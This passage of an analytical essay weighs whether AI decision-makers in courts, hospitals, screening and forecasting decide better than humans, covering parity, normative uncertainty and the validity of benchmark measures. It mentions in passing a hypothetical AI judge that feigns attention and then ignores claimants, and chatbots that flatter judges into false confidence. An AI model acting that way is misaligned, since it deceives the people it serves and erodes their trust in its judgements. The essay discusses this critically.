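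Ratings of fairness also don't show whether a process is fair. A judge who has secretly decided against a claimant might still listen to her warmly and leave her satisfied. Another judge might consider every argument carefully but get a poor rating for seeming cold. An AI judge could ask a claimant for her story, thank her for it and then ignore it, and this might reduce the fairness gap as much as a real hearing would.

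Opinions also change with familiarity. Huq suggests that what strikes people as dehumanising today may seem ordinary to their children. If that happened, ratings of AI judges would rise without any change in how the judges worked. Tasioulas would say that answerability had still been lost and people had stopped noticing.

Governments still have good reason to care about these ratings. Some research has found that people are more willing to obey the law when they feel officials have treated them fairly, although other researchers have challenged the evidence. A court the public regards as illegitimate may have trouble enforcing even correct rulings. But these are reasons to care about the effects of seeming fair. A claimant who wants a hearing usually wants the judge to take her evidence into account, and would feel cheated if she learned that it had made no difference.

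### Legal rights concerning automated decisions

European law limited automated decisions long before modern AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing judgements about a person's conduct on automated profiles. The main rule in the European Union is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it or where the person explicitly consents.

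Under EU guidance, a decision falls outside the rule if a human meaningfully reviews it, but Huq notes that the regulation doesn't explain how to judge the quality of that review. The EU's Court of Justice closed one loophole in 2023 by holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The EU's later AI Act also bans some government uses of AI, as The Regulatory Review points out.

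The UK kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically in many more circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive information such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention afterwards if they ask. This gives people something like a hearing and an appeal. The law doesn't require the human to be more accurate than the program, so someone who asks for human intervention may get a decision that a person can answer for but that is more likely to be wrong.

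## The view that sometimes nothing is better, or nobody knows what is

Suppose again that a human tribunal wrongly decides 120 of 1,000 claims and an AI system wrongly decides 80, but only the human judges can answer for their rulings. Someone who cares about both accuracy and answerability might know all this and still be unable to say which decides better. Some philosophers think this can happen because neither does. Others think one may well decide better, but nobody can tell which because nobody is sure how much answerability matters. More thought could, at least in principle, resolve that uncertainty, but it can't identify the better tribunal if neither is better.

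### Two careers and a small raise

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He gave the example of choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) gives a similar example. A woman who cares only about financial security and artistic pleasure must choose between working as an accountant and as a musician. Accounting offers more security and music more pleasure. After careful thought, she judges that neither career is better overall.

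The careers may not be equally good, even if she is torn between them. If they were, they would deserve the same score, say 70. An extra $500 a year from the accounting firm would then raise that job to 71 and make accounting the better career. But few people torn between the two careers would think that $500 settled the matter, and if it doesn't, the original jobs were not equally good.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives its general form:

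1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

The same test works on deciders. Suppose engineers reduce the AI system's wrong rulings from 80 to 79. The system is now better, but someone who couldn't rank the two tribunals before probably still can't, so she didn't regard them as equally good. A single score for each tribunal can't represent her view, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

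One career or tribunal may really be better, and she may just not know which. Chang answers this objection with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where all that matters is how good each tastes to the person choosing. Someone who has tried both seems to know everything relevant, but may still find that neither tastes better, even with whipped cream added to the pie. This is fairly convincing, although people may be worse at judging small differences in their own enjoyment than the example assumes.

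In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues that such options are still comparable. She thinks there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, since he is more creative. Chang thinks that a small change of a single kind can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

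Chang and many other philosophers think that people can justify choosing one option over another only if the two are comparable. If the tribunals are on a par, a government could still have good reason to choose either one.

### Whether "better" is only vague

John Broome thinks that the word "better" is merely vague in such cases. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that accounting is the better career. A $500 raise may not settle the matter, just as one more hair may not settle whether a man is bald. On this view, the small-improvement argument fails because its starting premise, that neither career is better, is indeterminate rather than true.

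Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability. As the accountant's salary rises from almost nothing to a fortune, music is better at first and accounting is better by the end. Suppose that in some range between, it is simply false that either is better. The upper edge of that range is surely blurred, since no exact dollar makes accounting better. Within the blur it is false that music is better, but neither true nor false that accounting is. Broome holds that if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better. Accounting would then be better throughout the blur, which contradicts the assumption that this was indeterminate. Since he thinks the blur is undeniable, he rejects the range. But his principle is controversial, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other philosophers have produced many counterexamples to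 it.

Vagueness may also undermine Chang's argument from a series of sculptors. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but someone who repeats this reasoning often enough ends up calling a single grain a heap. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang makes the same mistake with the phrase "comparable with".

Chang thinks that hard comparisons differ from borderline cases of baldness. If people agree to count a borderline man as bald, there is nothing more to find out. But if the woman just decides to call accounting "better", Chang would say that how the careers compare is still an open question. That seems to match how such choices feel. A supporter of Broome could reply that the woman still feels uneasy because so much depends on her choice, and that a borderline case of baldness would feel much the same if a man's whole future depended on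 it.

The table shows what each diagnosis would imply about the two tribunals.

| Diagnosis | Is it true that the AI decides better? | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Perhaps, but nobody can tell | More evidence or more thought |
| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false | A sharper definition of "better" |
| Parity | No, and the humans don't either | A commitment to one value over the other |
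| Incomparability | No, and the humans don't either | Nothing about the merits of the two tribunals |

Under each of these diagnoses, nobody is entitled to say that the AI decides better. But if "better" is vague, an agency could define it as "makes fewer wrong rulings" and then truthfully say that the AI is better in that sense. If the tribunals are on a par, adopting that definition replaces the original question with an easier one.

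### Ranking only where reasonable weightings agree

The economist Amartya Sen developed a way to rank options without settling this dispute. People consider every weighting of the relevant values that they find acceptable, and rank one option above another only if it scores higher under every such weighting. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

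Let w be how bad it is for a claimant to lose a judge who can answer for the ruling, as a fraction of how bad a wrong ruling is. Suppose people disagree about w but all accept that it lies between 1/50 and 1/10. The human tribunal's total is 120, one for each wrong ruling. An AI system's total is its number of wrong rulings plus 1,000w, because all 1,000 claimants lose a judge who can answer for the ruling.

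| Decider | Total if w = 1/50 | Total if w = 1/10 | Compared with the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, 120 wrong rulings | 120 | 120 | – |
| AI, 110 wrong rulings | 130 | 210 | Worse |
| AI, 80 wrong rulings | 100 | 180 | Unranked |
| AI, 79 wrong rulings | 99 | 179 | Unranked |
| AI, 10 wrong rulings | 30 | 110 | Better |

As in the small-improvement argument, the AI that makes 79 mistakes is better than the one that makes 80, but neither is ranked against the humans. People who disagree about answerability can still agree that the most accurate system is better than the humans and the least accurate one is worse.

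The ranking depends heavily on which weightings count as acceptable. If someone persuades the others that w could reasonably be 1/5, even the AI that makes only 10 mistakes has a total of 210 and no longer ranks above the humans. The method therefore turns some of the disagreement into an argument about who is being reasonable.

Chang objects that partial orderings don't capture every attitude a person can have towards two options, because a gap in the ranking could mean either parity or incomparability. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang also argues that parity can't be represented by overlapping ranges, such as 100 to 180 for one tribunal and 120 for the other. This matters for understanding value, but it matters less to a government that only wants to know which systems are clearly better than its judges.

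Being unable to rank two options is no reason to put off choosing between them. Sen used the example of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better, although either was better than starving. Similarly, people in a country where claimants wait ten years for a hearing may be unable to rank human and AI tribunals, but they might reasonably think either would be better than the wait.

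### Whether hard choices are beyond AI

Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that parity limits what AI can do. Developers train a machine-learning program to raise or lower a single number, which an objective function calculates from the program's results. If options are on a par, a single number can't represent how good each one is. Goodman accepts that AI often predicts better than people and that people should delegate many decisions to it. But he thinks that AI can't make hard choices, which are choices between options on a par, and that better engineering won't change this because the obstacle is philosophical.

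Goodman makes a similar objection to programs designed to learn what people value by watching them. Suppose Alice chooses apple pie over lemon sorbet, and likes pie even better with cream. A program that assumes each dessert has a single value for her will infer that she would also choose pie with cream over sorbet. If pie and sorbet are on a par, this doesn't follow, and she could reasonably choose sorbet tomorrow. Goodman also adopts Chang's view that people can create new reasons by committing to an option, and Alice's past choices can't reveal a commitment she hasn't yet made.

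Kozlovski grants that an algorithm could easily be written to give answers in hard choices, but he objects that using it would harm the person who has to choose. When there is a right answer, he says, people are like detectives looking for it, but in a hard choice they are more like authors. A woman who chooses music over security is partly deciding what sort of person to be, and she gives up that power if she lets a program choose. He doesn't think people should keep every important or personal decision for themselves. They already let programs drive cars and trade stocks, and if there were a correct answer about which job suited someone, it would be absurd to ignore it because the decision was personal.

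Kozlovski's version seems stronger, because a program can pick one of two options that are on a par, just as a person can toss a coin. Developers could also have a program score security and pleasure separately and report that neither career wins on both. But his argument is mainly about people's choices in their own lives. When a judge settles a hard question about someone's benefits, the claimant doesn't choose the answer, whether the judge is a human or a machine.

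Goodman's main example is a hiring program whose developers have to choose a definition of fairness. He cites an overview that lists more than twenty definitions, many of which conflict, and concludes that some are on a par, so people must commit to one. A company that uses whatever definition is already in its software, without choosing it, has not made that commitment. However, a conflict between two definitions shows only that someone has to choose, and one of them might still be better for the purpose. Goodman also accepts that developers can build a definition into an AI system once people have committed to it. So even if he is right about parity, his argument supports having people choose the objective, but doesn't show that they should decide about each applicant.

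Parity would also complicate the tests researchers use to rank deciders. Suppose a test has 100 cases, and in 30 of them two options are on a par but the answer key lists only one. A decider who gets the other 70 right and picks at random between the two options in these 30 will score about 85% without making a mistake. Another decider could score 100% by sharing the leanings of whoever wrote the key.

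### When nobody is sure what matters

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) examines what to do when one option may be better but people are unsure what would make it better. She calls this normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains when all the other facts are known. Suppose a driverless car can't avoid hitting either five people or one. Even if its sensors predicted exactly how badly each person would be hurt, an engineer who knew this could still be unsure whether the car should turn.

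The engineer would be unsure even if nobody else had a say, so this is not the same as disagreement. It also differs from the technical problem of making a machine do what people intend. Cox mentions a children's television programme in which children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and the robot throws the children in the bin. Unlike the engineer, the children knew what they wanted, but they asked for it badly.

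Cox first uses normative uncertainty against the argument that courts need human judges because a machine can't give the reasons that produced its rulings. She argues that even a conscientious human judge often shouldn't give the reasons that produced their own rulings.

In Cox's imaginary case, a driverless car is speeding towards a crowded junction. A security researcher named Turner hacks it and makes it swerve, saving the crowd but hitting a cyclist named Primo, who sues her. Judge Mann thinks two legal theories are equally likely to be correct. Under one, Turner must pay because she used Primo's body as a means of saving others. Under the other, public necessity is a complete defence. Both theories imply that the answer is obvious and that the opposite ruling would be a serious mistake. Since Mann has no reason to favour either theory, Cox thinks he can rationally toss a coin.

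Suppose the coin favours Turner. If Mann writes that the case was hard and that he tossed a coin, his ruling is wrong under both theories, since each implies that the case was easy. If he writes only that public necessity is a complete defence, the ruling has a 50% chance of being right. A judge who wants to rule correctly will therefore leave the coin out of his opinion, which then won't explain how he reached the result. Cox thinks the same problem often arises when a judge finds one theory more likely than the other, or breaks the tie by asking which party can better afford the loss.

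This weakens Tasioulas's claim that human judges can at least give genuine explanations, though less than it may seem to. If Mann gave some weight to a theory that let judges admit that a case was close, he could disclose more. He also took the reasons in his opinion seriously, unlike a judge who rules against a tenant because he dislikes her and then offers excuses. Cox shows that good judges sometimes have reason to give incomplete explanations. Human judges might still explain their rulings truthfully more often than machines do.

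### Two mistakes in fixing an objective

On the Better Decision Argument, Cox says that a claim to a better decision is little comfort if nobody is sure what "better" means. Huq would keep programs away from ethical decisions, but Cox suspects that this exception rests partly on technical limits, which matter less now that language models can write passable moral arguments. She argues that it would be irrational in two ways for designers to respond to the uncertainty by building the most plausible theory into the machine.

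A machine may choose an option that another option dominates across the plausible theories. Suppose the designers are 51% confident in a theory on which rulings X and Y are equally acceptable, and 49% confident in a theory on which X is wrong and Y is right. A machine that follows only the first theory may issue X, at a 49% risk of doing wrong. Issuing Y would avoid that risk and be no worse on the first theory.

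The machine also ignores how much is at stake. Suppose the designers have 60% credence, or degree of belief, in a theory that gives X a value of 1, and 40% credence in a theory that gives it −100. Both theories give Y a value of 0. The expected value of X is then:

> 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−100) = −39.4

Y's is 0, so Y is the better bet even though the favoured theory recommends X. At these stakes, X would be worth choosing only if the designers were more than 99% confident in the favoured theory.

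Cox thinks this gives claimants a new reason to want individual attention. A case may have a feature that doesn't matter under the theory built into the machine but matters a great deal under one its designers thought less likely to be true. A wise judge could notice this and rule differently.

The argument about stakes assumes that people can compare values across theories. The calculation treats one unit of value on the first theory as equal to one unit on the second. If a unit on the second were worth only a thousandth as much, the −100 would become −0.1, and X would have an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.56. Neither theory determines which conversion is right. Some theories don't assign amounts of value and only classify acts as permitted or forbidden. Cox acknowledges this difficulty and doesn't claim to have solved it.

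The dominance argument avoids the problem because it needs only each theory's own ranking of the options. But it covers fewer cases, and the flaw it identifies is easier to fix, since designers could have the machine use the rival theory whenever the favoured one ranks the options equally. Designers who want to take stakes into account in other cases need a method of comparison that philosophers haven't agreed on.

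### Machines that ask and judges who must rule

Both criticisms apply to machines with a fixed objective, but developers can build other kinds. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people want. In a setup called an assistance game, a machine tries to achieve a person's objective without knowing exactly what that objective is, so it may act cautiously or ask questions. In the example above, it could choose Y or ask before issuing X.

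Cox welcomes this, but notes that these systems usually treat people's choices as evidence of their objectives. People often choose things they don't think they should, and her example is the weekly reports of how long she spends on her phone. Goodman objects more fundamentally that if two options are on a par, there may be no hidden objective for the machine to discover. But a machine that asks could still be useful then, because the person could commit to one of them by answering.

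People have to choose under normative uncertainty too. A judge can't postpone a ruling until philosophers agree, and one who simply follows her favourite legal theory makes both mistakes that Cox finds in machines. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer human decisions only if humans handle it better, which would need evidence.

Cox accepts that someone has to decide, and thinks a better question is how much to decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice. A machine with a fixed objective settles thousands of cases in advance, while a judge can settle them one at a time. Drivers have no time to think, so they need broad rules, such as never swerving for a squirrel, even if the same rule works badly for kangaroos. Cox therefore thinks a broad scope probably suits driverless cars. A narrower scope may suit courts, because they exist partly to confront hard cases.

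The scope can also change the result. Cox adapts an example that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager devised for courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if she made a contract and broke it, and a judge gives equal credence to three legal theories.

| | Was there a contract? | Did she break it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theory 2 | Yes | No | No |
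| Theory 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Total credence in "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If the judge takes the likelier answer to each issue, she finds a contract and a breach and holds the defendant liable, but if she takes the likelier answer to the whole case, the defendant wins. The three theories don't determine which method she should use, and designers who wanted a machine to weigh the same theories would face the same choice.

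Despite her criticisms, Cox thinks that machines may help with openly normative questions. No judge has a theory that covers every case, but a language model might help a judge organise her views, notice where her principles conflict and see connections she had missed. The judge would still decide, and could assess each suggestion on its merits without knowing how the model produced it. Judges have already begun to experiment with language models, and one on the District of Columbia Court of Appeals used ChatGPT to test his intuitions about what counts as common knowledge.

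Cox also lists serious risks, including leaks of confidential deliberations and the loss of skills that judges no longer practise. She cites research by Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz suggesting that AI help with legal analysis may improve weak students' work but make the best students' work worse. Chatbots also tend to flatter their users, so an uncertain judge might become more confident without finding a better reason for her ruling.

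## Does the recorded outcome stand for what the decision is for?

People who agree on what a decision is for may still be unable to record whether it worked. A school that wants its pupils to understand mathematics records their exam marks, and a hospital that wants its patients to recover counts how many return within 30 days. Exam marks and readmissions are proxies, measurable substitutes for what people care about. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to measure. If it is poor, one decision-maker can do better than another on the recorded outcome and still be worse at achieving the decision's purpose.

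### Cost in place of need

The best-known example is a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This care is expensive, so hospitals want to offer it to the people it will help most. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the program's inputs, target and predictions, along with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

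The program gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the extra care, and asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

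The disparity arose even though race was not an input, because the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Likely reasons include poverty, discrimination, mistrust of doctors and the difficulty of getting to a clinic.

As a predictor of cost, the program treated Black and white patients much alike. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2025), shows that among patients with the top 5% of scores, care later cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Comparing predictions with bills would have revealed little sign of bias against Black patients. More accurate cost predictions wouldn't have helped, since even perfect ones would still have ranked Black patients below white patients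 who were no sicker.

Cost was an understandable choice of target because the extra care exists partly to save money, sicker people usually cost more, and insurers already record every bill. But the program's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, and cost was a poor measure of need for people who had trouble getting care.

Obermeyer and his colleagues estimated the disparity by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure does not predict what a better program would achieve, because the swaps used facts about patients' health that no program could have in advance. When the researchers trained new programs on different targets, the Black share of the highest-risk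 group was 14.1% for a program that predicted cost and 26.7% for one that predicted chronic conditions.

They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. The original had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients in a national dataset. According to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, the new version reduced this by 84%, to fewer than 8,000.

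Illness is also a proxy, though a closer one. Autor points out that the approach assumes the people with the greatest needs will benefit most from the extra care. A patient with advanced kidney failure may need more care than almost anyone, yet gain less from a nurse's weekly phone call than someone newly diagnosed with diabetes. To find out who benefits, a hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the extra care, which is much harder than counting diagnoses.

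Eight of the top US health insurers declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. New York regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program, to stop using it or show that it did not discriminate. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule barring hospitals and insurers that take federal money from discriminating through such tools. That rule addresses the disparity but would do little about a target that was equally wrong for everybody.

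### Diagnosis in place of emergency care

Correct diagnoses are a convenient standard for much the same reason that cost is. Hospital records usually show in the end what was wrong with a patient, but rarely what would have happened with different treatment.

The percentages in Semafor's emergency-room headline come from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026), which reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series of models.

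| Cases | What the researchers measured | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 difficult published cases | Correct diagnosis somewhere in the list | 78.3% | Less accurate than the model on the 101 cases with a human comparison |
| 20 teaching cases | Answers with a perfect score for written reasoning | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (trainees) |
| 5 management cases | Median score for choosing next steps | 89% | 34% |
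| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | Median score for diagnosis and supporting reasons | 97% | 74% (difference not statistically significant) |
| 5 primary-care cases | Estimated probability of illness before and after a test | Similar to the older GPT-4 | Estimates varied more than the models' |
| 76 emergency patients | Exact or very close diagnosis at triage | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |

The emergency experiment is the most realistic. The model and two senior hospital doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the text of real patients' records at three points: at triage by a nurse, after an emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At triage, the model had an exact or very close diagnosis for 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the doctors. By admission, when more information was available, the model had one for 62 patients and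 the doctors for 60 and 53. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at the third.

An earlier version, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, explains the grading in more detail. Two of the study's authors, both internists, read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then scored every list from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it, and a 4 or 5 counted as exact or very close. They could hardly ever tell the model's lists from the doctors'. Later test results and visits constrained their standard, which made it firmer than asking which answer they preferred. It still involved judgement, and the two graders initially gave the same score only 54% of the time.

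The patients were a random sample of people whom the hospital had admitted to general medicine or intensive care, so the sample included nobody who was sent home instead. Much of the skill in triage is telling the few people with a dangerous illness from the many who feel very ill but will soon recover. A sample of people who all needed a bed can't show how often the model would raise a false alarm about people who didn't.

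A correct diagnosis also counted the same wherever it appeared in the list of five. This is reasonable for a second opinion that reminds a doctor of something she has overlooked, but less so for a decision-maker that must choose which diagnosis to act on first.

Brodeur and his colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, and write that emergency decisions often concern triage, immediate treatment and where a patient should go next, "and not diagnostic accuracy". Everyone worked only from text, without seeing scans or hearing the distress in a patient's voice. The model was not significantly better than doctors at listing diagnoses too dangerous to miss, though a test with only 18 cases could easily fail to detect a difference. Adam Rodman, one of Brodeur's senior co-authors, is quoted on the model's diagnostic performance in Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated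 in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*: "That does not mean that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care."

The publicity was less careful. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, who thought the paper was excellent, objected to the press release's claim that the model outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". Wei Xing pointed out that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong, so its errors could be concentrated among, say, elderly people or those who speak little English.

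The management scores, 89% against 34%, seem to come closer to measuring decisions because the questions concerned what to do next, but the scores came from a checklist. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique that *Science* also published as an online letter, describes a question about unexplained weight loss with 22 items that could earn points. An abdominal scan earned one point, as did asking whether the patient could afford food, and nobody lost points for ordering tests the patient didn't need. Listing everything will therefore score well on such a question. In a real hospital, unnecessary tests cost money, delay other patients and sometimes cause injuries.

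*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) names two ways a measure can fail. Construct underrepresentation means the measure covers only part of the quality it is meant to capture, as when a checklist ignores restraint. Construct-irrelevant variance means something else affects the score, such as how much a person or model writes. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the model and the doctors, because GPT-4, which also writes at length, scored only 42% on the same cases. The doctors' scores also came from an earlier study with different graders. So the model was probably better at naming sensible next steps, but the size of its lead is doubtful.

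OpenAI has since replaced the o1 models, and Brodeur and his colleagues expect newer ones to do as well or better. The 67.1% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what current AI can do, but the test still measures the same thing.

Some newer research comes a little closer to measuring decisions, such as which procedures to request. A supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, summarises a study by Ferber and colleagues that simulated an emergency department from past patients' records. AI models requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures and diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, compared with 38.3% and 78.1% for doctors. But the first measure doesn't count requests for irrelevant procedures, and no patient was treated on the basis of any request.

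### From a detected cancer to a death prevented

Breast screening has been through this problem for decades, so researchers know the steps between its score and its purpose unusually well. Screening exists mainly to prevent deaths from breast cancer. A death is rare and comes years after the mammogram, so researchers usually count something earlier:

- **Detection:** how many cancers radiologists find at screening.
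- **Interval cancers:** how many cancers women or their doctors discover after a clear mammogram and before the next one. These tend to be more aggressive.
- **Deaths:** how many women die of breast cancer over the following decade or more.

Detecting more cancers should lead to fewer interval cancers and then to fewer deaths, but it may not, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her to surgery, drugs and fear for no benefit. Harmless cancers still count toward the detection rate, so a program could achieve an excellent rate by finding many of them.

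The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists without AI, the standard method. In the AI group, the system rated the risk of cancer in each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones. Because radiologists made the decisions in both groups, the trial can't show that AI alone would decide better than a radiologist.

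Gommers, Lång and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The study was designed to test whether AI support was worse by more than 20%. It ruled that out but did not establish that AI support was better. Since AI support also reduced radiologists' reading work by about 44%, a health service short of radiologists has good reason to want it even if the two methods are equally good for patients.

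The figures in the table also show why detection alone is a weak guide. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Chance aside, the other 65 women had cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening, later, or never. Some of them will have gained a great deal from treatment two years earlier, while others may have had treatment they didn't need. The next round of screening should help separate these possibilities, because cancers that radiologists merely found early should be missing from it.

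MASAI goes further than most studies of medical AI because it measures interval cancers, but it doesn't measure deaths. A trial that did would need many more women and many more years, and the AI system would be obsolete by the end. It would be unreasonable to reject every new system until such a trial is over. But the evidence so far supports the claim that the AI-supported method finds more cancers, with no more interval cancers than an agreed limit. People who say it saves lives are inferring that these results lead to fewer deaths.

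### What language-model benchmarks measure

Most tests of language models stop much earlier than the MASAI trial did. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and developers use benchmarks to claim that a model is good at something broad, such as reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and record what each was claimed to measure, how it did so and what evidence supported the claim.

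About 78% of the papers defined the quality they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so about 59% of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

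Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline. The other two thirds can rank models against each other but can't support any claim that AI does better than people. Even when there is a baseline, it may be poor, as Wei and colleagues found when they reviewed such comparisons.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how a benchmark can mislead without anyone making an obvious mistake. AIME is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its questions are written to keep the arithmetic easy. Language models have had trouble with arithmetic on large numbers, and a benchmark built from AIME questions would not reveal that weakness.

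The review covers only papers published up to 2024, and when two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, but a hospital or agency that wants to rely on a benchmark shouldn't have to assume that the benchmark is valid.

We can check this by comparing models' benchmark scores with their results on a test closer to the decision's purpose. The *Nature Medicine* supplement describes a test called NOHARM, in which specialists rated the possible benefit and harm of 31 models' recommendations on 100 real requests for specialist advice. Recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and the models' safety was only moderately correlated with their scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge. A hospital that chose the model with the highest exam score would do better than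 one that chose at random, but it might well miss the safest model.

A measure can also be valid for one stage of a job but not another. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) reports a study in which 21 models were much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at the open-ended reasoning that comes first, when a patient's complaint is vague and could have almost any cause.

### Forecasts that are easy to score

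Forecasting seems to avoid these difficulties, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs ForecastBench, a test made up of questions about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have memorised the answers. In 2026 the institute announced that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

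Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that this means much. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its arguments can be judged on their merits. Some of them concern the human baseline, which comes from July 2024. The superforecasters in it worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. These objections are fair, but they matter less to a ministry that would otherwise rely on its own staff.

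Good Judgment's main complaint about ForecastBench concerns its questions. Many come from standard data series, such as share prices and temperatures. Others come from public forecasting sites, and Good Judgment quotes two, which ask whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can settle these questions by checking a database. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where there is little data to go on.

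Questions that are easy to score can differ from the questions people need answered. A foreign minister may want to know whether sanctions will weaken a hostile government. A forecaster might instead ask whether that country's currency will lose a fifth of its value by December. That question has a clear answer, but the currency could collapse while the government grew stronger. Comparing models reliably takes hundreds of clear answers, which is a reason for ForecastBench to use questions like the one about the currency. Skill at those questions may carry over to questions like the minister's, since people who forecast one kind of event well often forecast others well too, but whether that holds for models needs testing.

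Good Judgment also suspects that models copy prediction-market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. A company that only wants a good probability might not care where it came from. But a model that depends on market prices is of little use for questions that have no market, and people are most likely to pay for advice on those questions.

The evidence in the other direction is weaker than Good Judgment suggests. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system did about as well as the market at predicting US interest-rate decisions, and says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market at this. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% probability while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. If the market's probability was 92%, its squared error was 0.08² = 0.0064 and the superforecasters'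 was 0, a tiny difference on a single event. An interest-rate decision is also the kind of question that anyone can settle from a public record.

Good Judgment proposes a new competition with questions nominated by public and private decision-makers. This would improve the choice of questions, but the competition would still measure accuracy, not usefulness. A forecast is useful to a shipping company if it leads to a better choice of route. If the company would send its ships around Africa whenever the risk of attack was above 5%, forecasts of 30% and 60% would be equally useful to it, even though they would receive different scores.

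### Whether to decide by prediction at all

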